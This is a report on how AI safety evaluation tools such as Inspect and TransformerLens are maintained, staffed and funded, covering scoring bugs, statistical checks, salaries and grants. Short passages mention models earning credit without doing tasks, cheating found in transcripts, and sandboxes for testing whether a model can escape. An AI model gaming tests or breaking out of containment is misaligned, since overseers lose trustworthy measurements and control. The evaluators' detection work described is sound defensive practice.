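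The maintainers give each evaluation a version such as 4-B. The number goes up when a change could affect scores, and the letter changes when users have to run the test differently. Anyone comparing a model tested under version 3 with one tested under version 4 has to retest one of them. That can be expensive for long agent tasks, and impossible if the provider has withdrawn the older model.

### Tests that run but measure the wrong thing

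A silent failure leaves a test running but makes its score wrong or misleading. Inspect's maintainers fixed several in October 2026. Two standard scorers had given full marks whenever their text cleanup reduced the correct answer to an empty string. A blank option in a multiple-choice question could shift the letters of the other options. When a user ran several Hugging Face models at once, Inspect could generate all the answers with the first request's model and settings, so results attributed to one model might have come from another.

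Any of these faults could occur without an error message. Users would see an ordinary-looking percentage and might suspect a problem only if it was far from what they expected.

The fault can also be in a particular test. scBench gives a model ten minutes per task by default, including the time to download the data. The first download averages about four minutes but can take up to ten, so a model may run out of time before it starts the task. Inspect Evals recommends doubling the limit. A researcher who missed that advice could easily blame the model for a low score caused by a slow download.

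Evaluations can break or change behavior when their dependencies are updated. In 2025 Arcadia Impact collected complaints from users, including staff at AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some evaluations had stopped working when a Hugging Face library moved to version 4.0.0. Arcadia Impact warned that such a change can also make other evaluations behave differently without anyone noticing. Users also reported badly configured tools, and some distrusted the shared implementations enough to run their own checks, which reduced the benefit of sharing.

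Reading the logs is the main defence against misleading scores, because a model can score zero either because it lacked the skill or because a command failed for every model. AISI increasingly analyses transcripts alongside scores, according to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, partly because agent tests depend on so much software that bugs can make a task unsolvable. High scores need checking too, since a model may find the answer without doing the work. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* reports that the centre has used AI tools to search its transcripts for cheating and then fixed the problems it found.

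### Eight months of checking other people's tests

Abbas and colleagues describe how their team handled these problems during the first eight months of Inspect Evals. The volunteers began with a written plan covering the test's scope, scoring and verification. They then worked in pairs and ran each other's evaluations on part of the data. Reviewers also read logs to confirm that a strong model or a person could complete the tasks.

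The central check was to run a leading model on the new version and see whether its score came within 5% of the published result. Larger differences were fairly common, usually because the published description left out details such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. A contributor then had to investigate without knowing whether the fault was in the new code or in that description.

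Cost limited how thorough these checks could be. Contributors ran the full dataset when they could, but often used a random subset, spending at most $100 or covering 10–20% of the data. Sampling makes a 5% threshold hard to interpret. If a model correctly answers half the questions on a large benchmark, its score on 100 random questions will be more than five percentage points away from its true average about a quarter of the time. The check could therefore reject a correct implementation or accept a faulty one.

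Running each question several times removes some of the noise. The team decided how many times by testing a model on 100 random samples, ten times each, and then looking for a number of runs *K* that satisfies

*E*[*σᵢ*²] / *K* ≪ Var(*x̄*)

Here *σᵢ*² is how much the score on question *i* varies between runs, *E* is the average over all questions, and Var(*x̄*) is how much the questions' average scores differ from one another. Once the left side is much smaller than the right, more runs add little.

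In Amanfu's figures for scBench, the average variation between runs with Claude Haiku was 0.093 and the variation between tasks was 0.180. The standard error of the overall score, meaning the typical size of its chance error, is then roughly √((0.180 + 0.093/*K*)/30), where *K* is the number of runs per task. That comes to 9.5 percentage points for one run and 8.1 for six, and it stays above 7.7 however many runs are added. Reducing it much further would require more tasks.

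Abbas and colleagues also implemented two ways to compare models. The simpler one treats the two scores as independent and combines their standard errors:

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

On scBench, GPT-5.1 scored 43.3% with a standard error of 9.2 points, and Sonnet 4.5 scored 30.0% with a standard error of 8.5. The difference has a standard error of 12.5 points and a 95% confidence interval of about −11 to +38 points, which is too wide to show which model is better.

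The other method compares the two models question by question, since both answered the same ones. It divides the standard deviation of the per-question score differences by √*N*, where *N* is the number of questions. If both models tend to fail on the same hard questions, that shared difficulty cancels out and the interval narrows. Leaderboards that rank models by average score alone don't let readers do either calculation.

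The paper usefully describes the practice but doesn't measure how well it worked. It concludes that the cohorts increased contributions while maintaining quality, but doesn't report how many volunteers finished, how much reviewing they needed, how many faults got through, or the failure rate for the 5% check. A funder couldn't use it to decide whether a cohort of volunteers produces more sound evaluations than the same money spent on one experienced engineer.

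Upkeep grows with the collection because contributors had to repeat the manual tests whenever an evaluation changed. The team named automating these tests as a priority, but automation won't solve every problem. Generality Labs says one evaluation still can't run on Python 3.13 or 3.14 because the project installs a package it needs only on older versions.

### Why Apollo and METR gave up their own frameworks

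Apollo Research had a lightweight framework that suited its needs and had run tens of thousands of samples on it. It still decided to switch to Inspect, the framework from what was then the AI Safety Institute (AISI), after testing it for three months. Part of the reason was to avoid duplicating work, because Apollo expected Inspect to gain features, such as secure sandboxes, that Apollo would need months to build alone. Apollo had also found it painful to convert its evaluations for partners who used other frameworks.

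Apollo expected that moving its existing evaluations might take weeks and introduce new bugs. It also disagreed with a basic design choice, because its own framework put more emphasis on type safety, which means automatically checking that each piece of code receives the right kind of data.

The Inspect team's responsiveness helped Apollo decide. Apollo often got good answers to complex questions within hours, and some features it asked for were ready the next morning. It came to believe that the team would maintain the software for at least a few years. That judgement was based as much on particular people as on the code, and J.J. Allaire, who led the team, has since moved to Meridian Labs.

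METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, made the same move later. It had built its own framework, Vivaria, in 2023. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports results for five models on the same tasks in both systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes about half the time.

| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) |
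|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

These estimates are very uncertain. The interval for Opus 4.5 in Vivaria runs from 104 to 1,285 minutes, so most of the differences in the table are weak evidence on their own. METR also compared scores task by task, a more sensitive test, and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. METR thought these models were somewhat sensitive to their prompts and agent program. When it ran three models on its updated set of tasks, the two frameworks gave very similar results.

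METR still had to repair its tasks when it changed evaluation frameworks. It removed 15 tasks and changed 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily get credit without doing the task.

METR also continued to maintain infrastructure. METR's *Comparison with Inspect* (2024) explains that Vivaria's users shared a central server, while Inspect's users ran it from the command line and sent each other log files. METR has since built Hawk, an open-source platform that again provides a shared service, this time built on Inspect. METR's *Hawk* page says that users list the tasks and models they want in a configuration file, and Hawk starts the isolated machines, manages access to the models and collects the results in a database. Each run gets its own Python environment, which METR says prevents conflicts between dependencies. Hawk reached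 version 3.7.2 in October 2026.

### The infrastructure around the framework

AISI has built a good deal around Inspect too. In June 2026 UK AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to this infrastructure with links to the code where it is open source. The UK AI Security Institute says that much of this work is invisible and rarely documented, and that every team attempting serious evaluation develops it from scratch. The Playbook divides it into five layers:

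- **Evaluate** is the framework for writing and running tests.
- **Isolate** covers the sandboxes, with stronger containment for riskier work.
- **Connect** sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, so that the organisation can audit use and control costs.
- **Run** provides researchers with machines, data and computing power.
- **Scale** uses supercomputers to host the largest open-weight models.

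Maintaining a framework involves choices such as how to isolate the model being tested. AISI offers plugins for Docker; for Kubernetes, which manages many containers at once; and for Proxmox, which runs full virtual machines for high-risk tests. Its guidance covers which tools the model may use, how hard it would be for the model to break out to the host machine, and what it can reach over the network. A question-and-answer benchmark may need no sandbox, but a test of whether a model can escape a sandbox needs a second barrier around it.

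The Playbook is a reasonable guide for engineers to the skills such a team needs, and it has more on cloud computing and security than on machine learning. It is less useful as evidence that another organisation could easily copy the system, because AISI spent two years building its own.

### Relying on one shared tool

Evaluators have the most reason to share work that they all need and that depends little on any particular test, such as connecting to a new model or fixing a security hole in the sandbox. When Anthropic's package broke Inspect, a single fix solved the problem for AISI, Apollo, METR and everyone else who installed the update.

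Scoring is a harder case because a shared mistake can affect many published results at once. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection could become a single point of failure and spread errors across the field. It could also encourage everyone to run the same tests and overlook abilities those tests don't cover.

Open code reduces the risk of depending on one team, since others may copy Inspect and continue developing it. More than 240 people have contributed to the framework, but it is unclear how many of them could take it over. A contributor who once fixed a model connection may know little about the sandbox code. Even with all the code available, it would be difficult to replace the people who publish eleven releases in a month.

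An independent framework also lets evaluators check whether scores depend on the software used to run the tests, a benefit that is easy to miss when comparing how much work frameworks take to maintain. METR needed a working version of Vivaria to see that GPT-4o and o3 scored differently in Inspect. METR's *Vivaria* page now recommends Inspect for new projects and says METR is winding down new development on Vivaria. Keeping a second full framework just for comparison would be hard to justify, but evaluators could keep small separate implementations of the few tests that matter most to their decisions.

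## How do engineers get this work, and what does it pay?

Most people who have described their route into this work were experienced software engineers before they worked on an AI safety tool. Some started by contributing code or volunteering. Others knew a maintainer, moved from a technology company or answered an advertisement. In 2025 and 2026, pay in published offers ranged from $5,000 a month with no stated benefits to more than $400,000 a year.

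### Starting with code or volunteer work

Matt Fisher, a Melbourne software engineer with about 20 years' experience, joined Arcadia Impact's AI Safety Engineering Taskforce as a volunteer in July 2024. By January 2025 he was a paid contractor and its main senior engineer, working 20 to 30 hours a week. This history comes from Arcadia Impact's 2025 funding proposal for Inspect Evals, which describes the backgrounds of all six team members.

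The taskforce also ran the volunteer cohorts that Abbas and colleagues describe, although it's unclear from the proposal whether Fisher took part in one. An employer can judge someone better from a cohort than from an interview, because the project manager sees five weeks of their work. But it's hard to tell how typical Fisher's experience is without a published count of how many volunteers went on to paid work.

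Accepted contributions can also lead to money without a formal programme. Bryce Meyer's 2025 Manifund proposal for TransformerLens included $3,000 for Fabian, a developer he was mentoring who had contributed to the library over the previous year. Anthony Duong worked on Inspect with funding in some months and without pay in others. He also contributed to Inspect Evals, where maintainers reviewed five of his six pull requests within three business days. Quick reviews help newcomers learn and let maintainers get to know the newcomers' work.

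However, most contributors can't expect a job from it. J.J. Allaire said in a UK AISI announcement that Inspect had accepted contributions from hundreds of users, far more than the project is ever likely to employ.

This route has also narrowed at Inspect Evals, which now requires contributors to get approval in advance. Newcomers can still list their own evaluations in the register, and Inspect Evals points them to a Generality Labs template with instructions and a quality checklist. This gives them work to show an employer, but they no longer get the detailed code review that earlier contributors had.

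TransformerLens still accepts code from outside contributors. In 2024 Meyer recommended writing tests for untested parts of the library as a good way to start. Larson has since said he wants to document adapter-writing well enough that contributors can add support for new models without knowing the library's internals.

### Knowing a maintainer, or moving from industry

Both of TransformerLens's recent primary maintainers got the role through someone they knew. At the end of March 2024, Joseph Bloom, who started SAELens, asked Meyer if he wanted to take over the library. Meyer began part time within days. He had nearly 15 years' experience, from embedded computing to API design, but had been involved in AI safety for only about nine months.

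Jonah Larson had spent a decade developing business software and other tools. Meyer, who had worked with him on several complex projects in a previous job, introduced him to the library. Larson followed the work on version 3.0 from summer 2025, started contributing that autumn and became primary maintainer in February 2026, when Meyer needed to step back.

Neither man mentions an open competition for the role. A small project with little money has good reason to choose someone whose work a maintainer already knows, but other engineers may never hear about the opening. Both men invited users to book a call with them, which is one way for an outsider to make contact.

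Meyer described himself as an engineer, not a researcher. He made up for this partly by asking about a dozen users what they needed from the library. His case suggests that an engineer can learn enough about the research on the job, at least when the previous developers are available to help.

The Inspect Evals team included several people from large technology companies. Celia Waggoner, who joined in December 2024 to manage the programme, had ten years in the industry and had risen from entry-level engineer to senior engineering manager at GoDaddy in under six years. Alexander Putilin, who started in February 2025, had more than 12 years' experience, including a period at Facebook. Jay Bailey worked as a software engineer at Amazon, took part in MATS, a mentoring programme for people entering AI safety research, and spent about a year and a half as a research engineer at AISI before Arcadia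 Impact hired him as technical lead.

Few engineers could copy the path that Husain recounts for Allaire, who came to AISI on sabbatical as an established software founder.

Contract work let some of these people change fields without giving up other jobs. Of the six, only Bailey planned to work full time. Putilin planned 4 to 8 hours a week while also contracting with Anthropic. Another member, a senior engineer at an Australian bank, worked 15 to 20 hours, and the most junior, an honours student, worked 10 to 15. Altogether they planned 109 to 133 hours a week, or about three full-time jobs. Arrangements like this suit people who want to try the work, but an engineer who needs a full income would have to earn the rest elsewhere.

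### What three employers ask for

**Northeastern University.** Northeastern University's *Principal Research Software Engineer- Khoury College of Computer Sciences* listing is for a post in Boston on NDIF. The engineer would work on both the part of the service that researchers see and the systems behind it. Those systems schedule jobs, route requests, set quotas, check who users are and what they may do, and record how the service is performing. The engineer would also:

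- run models in parallel across many graphics processors;
- deal with faults in security, stability and performance;
- set up automated testing and deployment;
- sort through bug reports and write release notes;
- work with researchers to add open models to the service.

At a large company, several teams would normally divide this work. Northeastern wants one person who can do all of it and who also knows interpretability research methods and the internals of Python and PyTorch.

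Applicants need a master's degree and at least six years as a staff-level engineer or as a research or staff scientist. Technology companies usually place "staff" above "senior", so an engineer who met this requirement literally would probably have well over ten years' experience, though a scientist could qualify sooner. The listing has no mention of managing people, which suggests the seniority comes from technical judgement and working without much supervision.

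A 2024 listing, Northeastern University's *Research Software Engineer- Khoury College of Computer Sciences*, makes that requirement look less firm. It requires only a bachelor's degree and one or two years as a software engineer, yet it gives nearly the same responsibilities as the principal engineer's listing, often in the same words. The principal engineer's listing does put more emphasis on parallel computing. The 2024 listing doesn't name NDIF, but it describes an open-source computing service for interpretability research and is almost certainly for the same project. An engineer who doesn't meet the principal's requirements could reasonably ask the team whether it has a more junior opening.

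The AI Security Institute's *Software Engineer* listing covers every level from junior to staff in the Core Technology team, which works on Inspect. It requires no degree or minimum years of experience. The institute selects mainly for Python skills, the ability to write good code quickly, communication and teamwork. Experience with cloud computing, security or running AI models is useful but not required.

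The sample tasks resemble the maintenance work in Inspect's release notes. An engineer might add a feature to a sandbox plugin, work with outside contributors, or find out why a company's updated software package has broken Inspect in the middle of a model test. Others might support a new kind of open model or build infrastructure for one research team.

At the UK AI Security Institute, security rules may be a bigger obstacle than experience. Everyone needs a criminal record check and basic clearance, and the institute strongly prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorism check, which it says usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK. It can consider technical applicants of any nationality. Openings also change, and by October 2026 the institute's *Current openings* page offered only an expression of interest for Core Technology.

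In March 2026, METR (2026) advertised for a cloud evaluations infrastructure engineer in Berkeley to look after its deployment of Inspect and of Hawk, the shared service METR built around Inspect. Applicants need eight years' professional experience with cloud infrastructure and detailed knowledge of Amazon's cloud services. Familiarity with AI safety is a bonus, as is knowing more about language models than most engineers do.

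The engineer would keep thousands of containers running at once, manage networks and permissions, and control costs. They would also share general office IT work, help new staff get set up, and be the first contact for technical support. This job is further from writing evaluation code than the AISI job, and would suit an experienced cloud engineer who wants to support this research without first becoming an AI specialist. METR says it can probably sponsor a US visa.

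### What the posts pay

Neither NDIF listing includes a salary. The closest published figure is in Northeastern University's *Research Software Engineer* (2025), which required four to six years' experience and was for a different project that connects home sensors to AI systems. Northeastern also advertised a research engineering job at a grade with a hiring range starting at $67,855. Dartmouth College's *Research Software Engineer* (2026) is a useful comparison because the job involves maintaining open-source neuroscience software on grant money. A principal engineer at NDIF would presumably earn more than Northeastern's ordinary research software engineers, but there is no published basis for estimating how much more.

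Private employers also advertise comparable jobs. Apollo Research's *Backend Software Engineer (Research team)* listing is for a job developing and maintaining evaluation libraries. Inference Jobs' *Open Source Software Engineer Jobs* page lists one job at Anthropic building research tools and one at LangChain, which makes open-source software for building AI applications.

Princeton University's *Independent Contractor (IC)* listing offers contractors an hourly rate for maintaining a public leaderboard of AI agent tests. The TransformerLens grant lists $10,000 for two months of Meyer's time, or $5,000 a month. Fabian's $3,000 can't be converted to a monthly rate because the proposal gives no period for it.

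| Type of post | Pay before tax | Date | Location | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government engineer, AI Security Institute | £65,000–£145,000 a year | June 2026 | London or another UK government office | Pension and paid leave on top |
| Nonprofit infrastructure engineer, METR | $285,548–$428,581 a year | March 2026 | Berkeley | None in this listing; METR describes benefits elsewhere |
| Evaluation tools engineer, Apollo Research | £100,000–£200,000 a year | Undated | London | Equity on top |
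| University engineer, Northeastern University | $75,200–$106,200 a year | July 2025 | Boston | Health insurance, retirement plan and paid leave on top |
| University engineer, Dartmouth College | $87,700–$109,600 a year | March 2026 | Hanover, New Hampshire | Not stated with the pay |
| Part-time contractor, Princeton University | $100 an hour, about $8,000 a month | Undated | Not stated | None stated |
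| TransformerLens grantee, Manifund | $5,000 a month | 2025 | Not stated | None stated |
| Research tools engineer at Anthropic, Inference Jobs | $300,000–$405,000 a year | Undated | San Francisco | Not stated with the pay |
| Open-source engineer at LangChain, Inference Jobs | $160,000–$225,000 a year | Undated | San Francisco | Not stated with the pay |

A repost of the vacancy, the AI Security Institute's *Software Engineer* (2026), supplies the date for the AISI figures.

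The bottom of METR's salary range is about 2.7 times the top of Northeastern's. The two posts require different experience, but that can't explain much of the gap, because NDIF asks for at least six years at an advanced level. Someone who met the requirements for its principal engineer post could also be a strong candidate at METR or Anthropic. Unless that post's unpublished salary is far above the university's other engineering pay, Northeastern has to attract people who care about the project, want to work in a university or prefer Boston.

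METR's pay range is close to Anthropic's, starting about $14,000 lower and ending about $24,000 higher. This fits the statement on METR's *Careers* page that its base salaries compete with those of top AI companies. The comparison leaves out company shares, which can be worth a lot at a frontier lab and which METR, as a nonprofit, can't offer. METR's general research and engineering post has the same minimum as the infrastructure job but a higher maximum of $503,116, and METR may pay exceptional researchers more than that.

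In London, Apollo's maximum is £55,000 above AISI's. AISI's published bands are more informative for applicants because they show how pay rises with level:

| AISI level | Total salary | Base salary | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £21,613 |
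| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £21,613 |

Total pay includes a technical allowance, which staff receive in their monthly pay and can spend as they like. The institute contributes 28.97% of base salary to the pension, which is between 14% and 18% of total pay. An engineer promoted from Level 6 to Level 7 gets higher total pay but no increase in the employer's pension contribution.

In its proposal, Arcadia Impact didn't give individual rates for its contractors. It expected £90,000 to cover three months of staff costs for the equivalent of about three full-time people, or about £10,000 a month each. This average covers managers, senior engineers and a student, so it doesn't show what any of them earned. Pay at Meridian Labs, which co-develops Inspect, and at Generality Labs, which maintains Inspect Evals, appears to be unpublished. Larson's introduction doesn't mention pay either.

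### Why a grant is worth less than a salary of the same size

The $5,000 a month for Meyer's work was less than the bottom of Northeastern's range, about $6,270 a month. The real gap was probably wider, because employers cover expenses that grantees and contractors usually have to pay themselves.

Paid leave and pensions can make a large difference when comparing a salary with a contractor's day rate. An AISI engineer earning £105,000 at Level 5 would have a package worth £122,851 including the pension contribution. With the minimum 25 days of annual leave and eight public holidays, the engineer would work 227 of the year's 260 weekdays. A contractor who takes the same time off without pay would need to charge about £541 a day to match that package. Dividing £105,000 by 260 gives only £404, which is about a quarter too little. The £541 rate doesn't account for sick pay, parental leave or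 training.

Princeton doesn't pay contractors for time off, so one who works the usual 20 hours a week loses about $2,000 for each week away. In return, contractors can choose when to work and take other jobs. For someone who already has health insurance and a pension through another employer or a partner, $100 an hour may be a very good rate.

Tax depends on the country and the terms of the grant. In the United States, an employee normally pays 7.65% of wages towards Social Security and Medicare, and the employer pays the same amount. A self-employed person pays both shares, although deductions and a ceiling on the Social Security part can reduce the total. Grantees may also need to set aside money for income tax that an employer would have withheld from each paycheck. Before accepting a grant, an engineer should find out whether it counts as self-employment income.

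UK law gives most employees at least a week's notice of dismissal after a month in a job, and their contracts often give more. Most US employees have no such legal right, so in this respect a salaried job there may be no safer than a contract. A two-month grant ends after two months unless someone renews it, and the grantee has to look for the next one while still doing the work. Grant-funded university jobs carry some of the same risk. Dartmouth's post, for example, depends on a grant, though the university describes it as regular and full time.

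Contracts can change quickly even when the work continues. While Arcadia Impact was running Inspect Evals with remote contractors, Jay said on an online forum that a restructuring was under way and that he wasn't sure about hiring.

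## How do charitable grants pay for maintenance?

Most publicly recorded charitable grants for these tools went to individual engineers and covered a month to a year of work. Funders usually pay for a defined piece of work with an end date, but software needs upkeep for as long as people use it. Engineers have therefore relied on money from several funders, and at least one worked unpaid between grants.

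### From application to payment

Until it closed in 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a well-known fund where individuals could apply for grants without an introduction. It was part of EA Funds, which pools donations from people interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. EA Funds counts more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each.

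The application itself is short. EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project* page advertises grants of $1,000 to $500,000 and a form that takes less than an hour. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, an LTFF payout report, describe what happened next. One of the fund's managers reviewed the applicant's budget, and the fund's chair and the director of EA Funds then checked the amount. Managers often set a stipend like this:

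1. Estimate what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry, in the same place.
2. Take 70% of that figure and compare it with the request.
3. If the two are close, pay what the applicant asked for.
4. If not, consider changing the amount, more readily downwards than upwards.

An engineer who could earn $180,000 would get about $126,000 under this rule, without health insurance, an office or administrative help. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, thought self-employed people generally needed 20–40% more than employees to cover such costs. By his estimate, a 70% stipend with no supplement is worth about as much as a job paying 50–58% of the industry salary.

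The fund accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023. The rate fell to 19.3% over the next eleven months, according to the fund's next payout report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). The fund had less money relative to demand, and it had also become stricter about interpretability grants because it thought other funders now covered that field better.

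*Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds* quotes the fund's promise of a decision within six weeks, and typically within three. The actual median in 2022–23 was 29 days. Payment took another one to six weeks, typically three and a half (EA Funds, 2021). These figures come from different years, but together they suggest about seven and a half weeks from application to payment. Applicants with an urgent need could ask for a faster decision and payment.

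### How regranting differs

A regrantor can skip most of this process. Manifund gives each regrantor a budget of at least $100,000, which they can award without asking a committee. Typical grants are $5,000 to $50,000, and the money can reach the recipient less than a week after the regrantor recommends the grant. Regrantors can also approach people who haven't applied.

Manifund's regrantors make grants alongside other jobs. Manifund would like them to spend at least five hours a month talking to grantees and writing up decisions. Its regrantors for 2025 included Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. That year 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, an average of about $154,000 each, according to Manifund.

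Software tools receive a small part of this money, even from Nanda, a regrantor who created one. His public ledger lists about $587,000 in donations, of which TransformerLens, SAELens and Inspect Evals received a total of $39,503, just under 7%. His largest grant, $200,000 to the research organisation Forethought, shows that regrantors can choose to give well above the usual range.

### TransformerLens, 2023 to 2026

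The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave Bryce Meyer $50,000 to build and improve open-source interpretability tools, in a grant it dates to August 2023. Meyer took over TransformerLens about eight months later, so the grant supported his work on tools before he had authority over the library. It is easy to confuse with another $50,000 LTFF grant, listed in the April 2023 payout report. That grant went to Joseph Bloom for six months of research on decision transformers, which are models that choose actions.

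The LTFF's grant listings reportedly include a year-long stipend of $90,000 for TransformerLens under April 2024, just after Meyer took over. The fund's published table of grants runs into that month but doesn't show it. If the listing is right, the stipend came to $7,500 a month and would have run out around spring 2025.

In 2025 Meyer asked for bridge funding on Manifund, at Nanda's suggestion. He requested $10,000 for two months of his own time and $3,000 for Fabian's, and set a full goal of $30,000, which he expected would let him manage the library for the rest of 2025. Nanda gave $13,000, which covered the first two items but was only 43% of the full goal. He disclosed that he had created TransformerLens and that several of his projects would benefit from the work, though he had no financial interest in it.

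The $13,000 was for TransformerBridge. Meyer already had a proof of concept and expected to reach a beta version within two months. He planned to use any further donations to "continue support for TransformerLens", so ordinary upkeep depended on money that the request might not raise. These priorities were reasonable because the redesign was meant to reduce the work of adding models, but someone still had to review pull requests and answer users in the meantime.

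Meyer later reported that the beta was out and covered about 90% of uses. He had decided to keep it in beta until it could do everything the old version did, and the finished release came out in April 2026. The two months Nanda paid for were a small part of the total.

In the same update, Meyer wrote that full-time development had funding "through the end of the year", but he didn't name the source. He probably meant 2025, since he was still running the project and version 3.0 was still in beta. Larson, his successor, doesn't name a funder in the release notes for version 3.0. There appears to be no public record of who, if anyone, has paid for the work in 2026.

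| Date | Funder | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Long-Term Future Fund | $50,000 | Meyer's work on interpretability tools |
| April 2024, unconfirmed | Long-Term Future Fund | $90,000 | A year's stipend for TransformerLens |
| 2025 | Nanda, through Manifund | $13,000 | Two months of Meyer's time, plus Fabian's work |
| Probably late 2025 | Not named | Not published | Full-time development to the end of the year |
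| 2026 | Not named | Not published | Unknown |

The library was widely used throughout this period. One commenter on the 2025 request counted more than 500 public code repositories that depended on it, including some from Meta, METR and Apollo Research. None of those organisations appears in the table, although any of them might have contributed code or money in other ways.

### Anthony Duong's seven months on Inspect

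Anthony Duong had already worked on SAELens and Neuronpedia when he asked Manifund donors to pay him to work full time on Inspect. He wanted to replace as much as possible of an industry salary of about $15,000 a month, and to find out whether he was suited to engineering for evaluations.

Hobbhahn knew Duong's earlier work and gave $10,000 for the first month. When that month went well, he gave another $10,000 for the second while they looked for longer-term funding. Each payment was 67% of the salary Duong had named, a fairly normal grant rate given the LTFF's 70% rule.

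The longer-term money didn't come in time. Duong worked for seven months, five of them unpaid, which brings his average grant income down to

$20,000 / 7 ≈ $2,857 a month

This is 19% of the industry salary. He would have earned $105,000 in seven months at that salary, or $73,500 at the 70% rate. The calculation covers only the two Manifund payments, before tax, and he may have had other income.

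In that time, maintainers accepted 56 of his pull requests: 28 to Inspect, 25 to Inspect Evals and three to two related packages. That is about $357 per pull request, although the count doesn't measure how much work each change took. Duong also wrote documentation and investigated bugs that didn't lead to an accepted pull request of his own.

His contributions included a way to edit scores, automatic refreshing of the keys that give access to models, and an adapter for tests written for another framework, Harbor. He prioritized features and fixes in Inspect, and worked through open issues in Inspect Evals when he was waiting for something in Inspect. This is a sensible way to use an engineer's time, but it would have been hard to specify in a grant application.

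The arrangement was very good value for Inspect's users, but it depended on Duong being able and willing to go without pay. At the end of the seven months he was still looking for long-term funding and had asked for a third $10,000.

### SAELens and Neuronpedia

SAELens and Neuronpedia also received small grants early on. In July 2023, two Manifund regrantors gave $25,000 to Bloom and $2,500 to Neuronpedia. Bloom's LTFF stipend had covered six months from February. The Manifund grant paid for another six months of research, during which he released SAELens. He now leads work on model transparency at AISI.

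At the time, Neuronpedia was a game, built by Lin, in which players tried to explain what individual parts of GPT-2 respond to. Manifund was its first donor. Lin later dropped the game to build tools for researchers, with LTFF support, and several other funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, then gave money to the project. He eventually closed the Manifund request because it no longer matched the project's finances. Nanda later gave $6,800 to SAELens and other projects by Decode Research.

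In a post asking for donations, Manifund presents the two 2023 grants as among its best. They made up about half a percent of the $5.2 million it had regranted, and Manifund chose them as examples after seeing how they turned out. An estimate of how often small grants produce useful tools would also have to count the similar grants that didn't produce any. The two projects are better evidence that small grants can start a tool than that they can maintain one, since Neuronpedia needed other funders within about a year.

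### Why small grants suit maintenance badly

The main difficulty is that grants end while maintenance costs continue. Nesbitt, who runs ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source packages, has kept it going with grants and contracts that each cover a year or two of server costs. In August 2026, he wrote that most of his time had been unpaid or subsidised by other contract work. He had just become a director of the Software Stewardship Lab, a Scottish nonprofit that hopes to offer open-ended stipends. But the stipends would be for people who study open source, and the lab still has to raise the money.

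Funders also tend to prefer new work. This has been a problem outside AI safety for OpenRefine, a free program for cleaning messy data. Its *2026 Funding Update and Budget Direction* (2026) estimates that a general-purpose developer costs $140,000 to $160,000 a year and says current funding is unlikely to support one. Funders favour clearly defined technical work with milestones over long-term stewardship. The project's last grant ended in December 2025, and its developer's contract ended two months later.

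AI safety funders have another reason to prefer new projects. Many practise hits-based giving, accepting that most grants will achieve little because a few may achieve a great deal. Good maintenance rarely looks like a hit, because if a maintainer spends a year preventing breakages, users may notice only that the software works.

The LTFF's managers disagreed about this kind of work when they considered an application from Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that runs websites and other online resources for people in AI safety. It asked for $99,330 to build and maintain them for a year with the equivalent of 1.25 full-time staff. The manager who investigated the application strongly supported it, but two others who looked closely weren't convinced that it met the fund's standard. They worried about the quality of the work and the number of projects, roughly 15. Habryka argued that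 good infrastructure often provides "illegible and diffuse support" and said many people had told him the group had helped them.

The managers voted to approve the grant. The fund generally leaned towards making a grant if one manager was very excited and the others were fairly neutral. A maintenance project could therefore get funded, but it needed a manager who already understood why the work mattered.

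The LTFF sometimes paid for upkeep explicitly. In April 2023, it awarded $60,000 for a year of developing and maintaining online resources for the effective altruism and rationality communities. Its preference for new work was therefore not absolute, but it still gives applicants a reason to describe upkeep as a new feature.

Another problem is that a year of one engineer's time costs several times as much as a typical regrant, but can still be too small a grant for larger funders. According to Manifund, Longview, a larger grantmaker, rarely considers anything below $200,000. OpenRefine's developer would cost too much for most regrantors but less than Longview usually considers. The LTFF could make grants of that size, which is one reason its closure matters to maintainers.

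To avoid a gap in funding, an engineer on a two-month grant would need to apply for the next one about a week after starting work, because the typical wait at a fund like the LTFF is seven and a half weeks. They wouldn't have much progress to show by then, and they might be turned down.

Sometimes the funder causes the delay. In 2025 EA Funds stopped processing new grants from 1 June to 31 July while it changed its legal structure. Applications submitted after 9 May had to wait until at least August, so someone who applied on 10 May waited about 12 weeks or longer. Afterwards, EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update* told applicants that registered charities would get priority and that individuals should allow extra time.

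The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) announced its closure the following year. The fund's *Closing the LTFF* gives several reasons, including that its managers had other work they considered more valuable and that grants to individuals could be legally complex. Together with other unusual grants, these took up a disproportionate amount of staff time. Anyone who had counted on applying again now has to approach a new funder with different priorities.

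Repeated small grants can work if the funder is reliable. The LTFF supported Logan Smith, an interpretability researcher, with $40,000 every six months for two years. That is similar to a two-year grant of $160,000, except that he couldn't be sure of the later payments when he started.

### What small grants do well

Speed is probably the strongest argument for regranting. A maintainer whose stipend runs out next month can't wait for a foundation's yearly planning cycle and may have to take another job. A few thousand dollars before the stipend ends could keep them on the project. If they leave and nobody else knows the tool well, a larger grant six months later may have to pay for someone to learn the code from the beginning.

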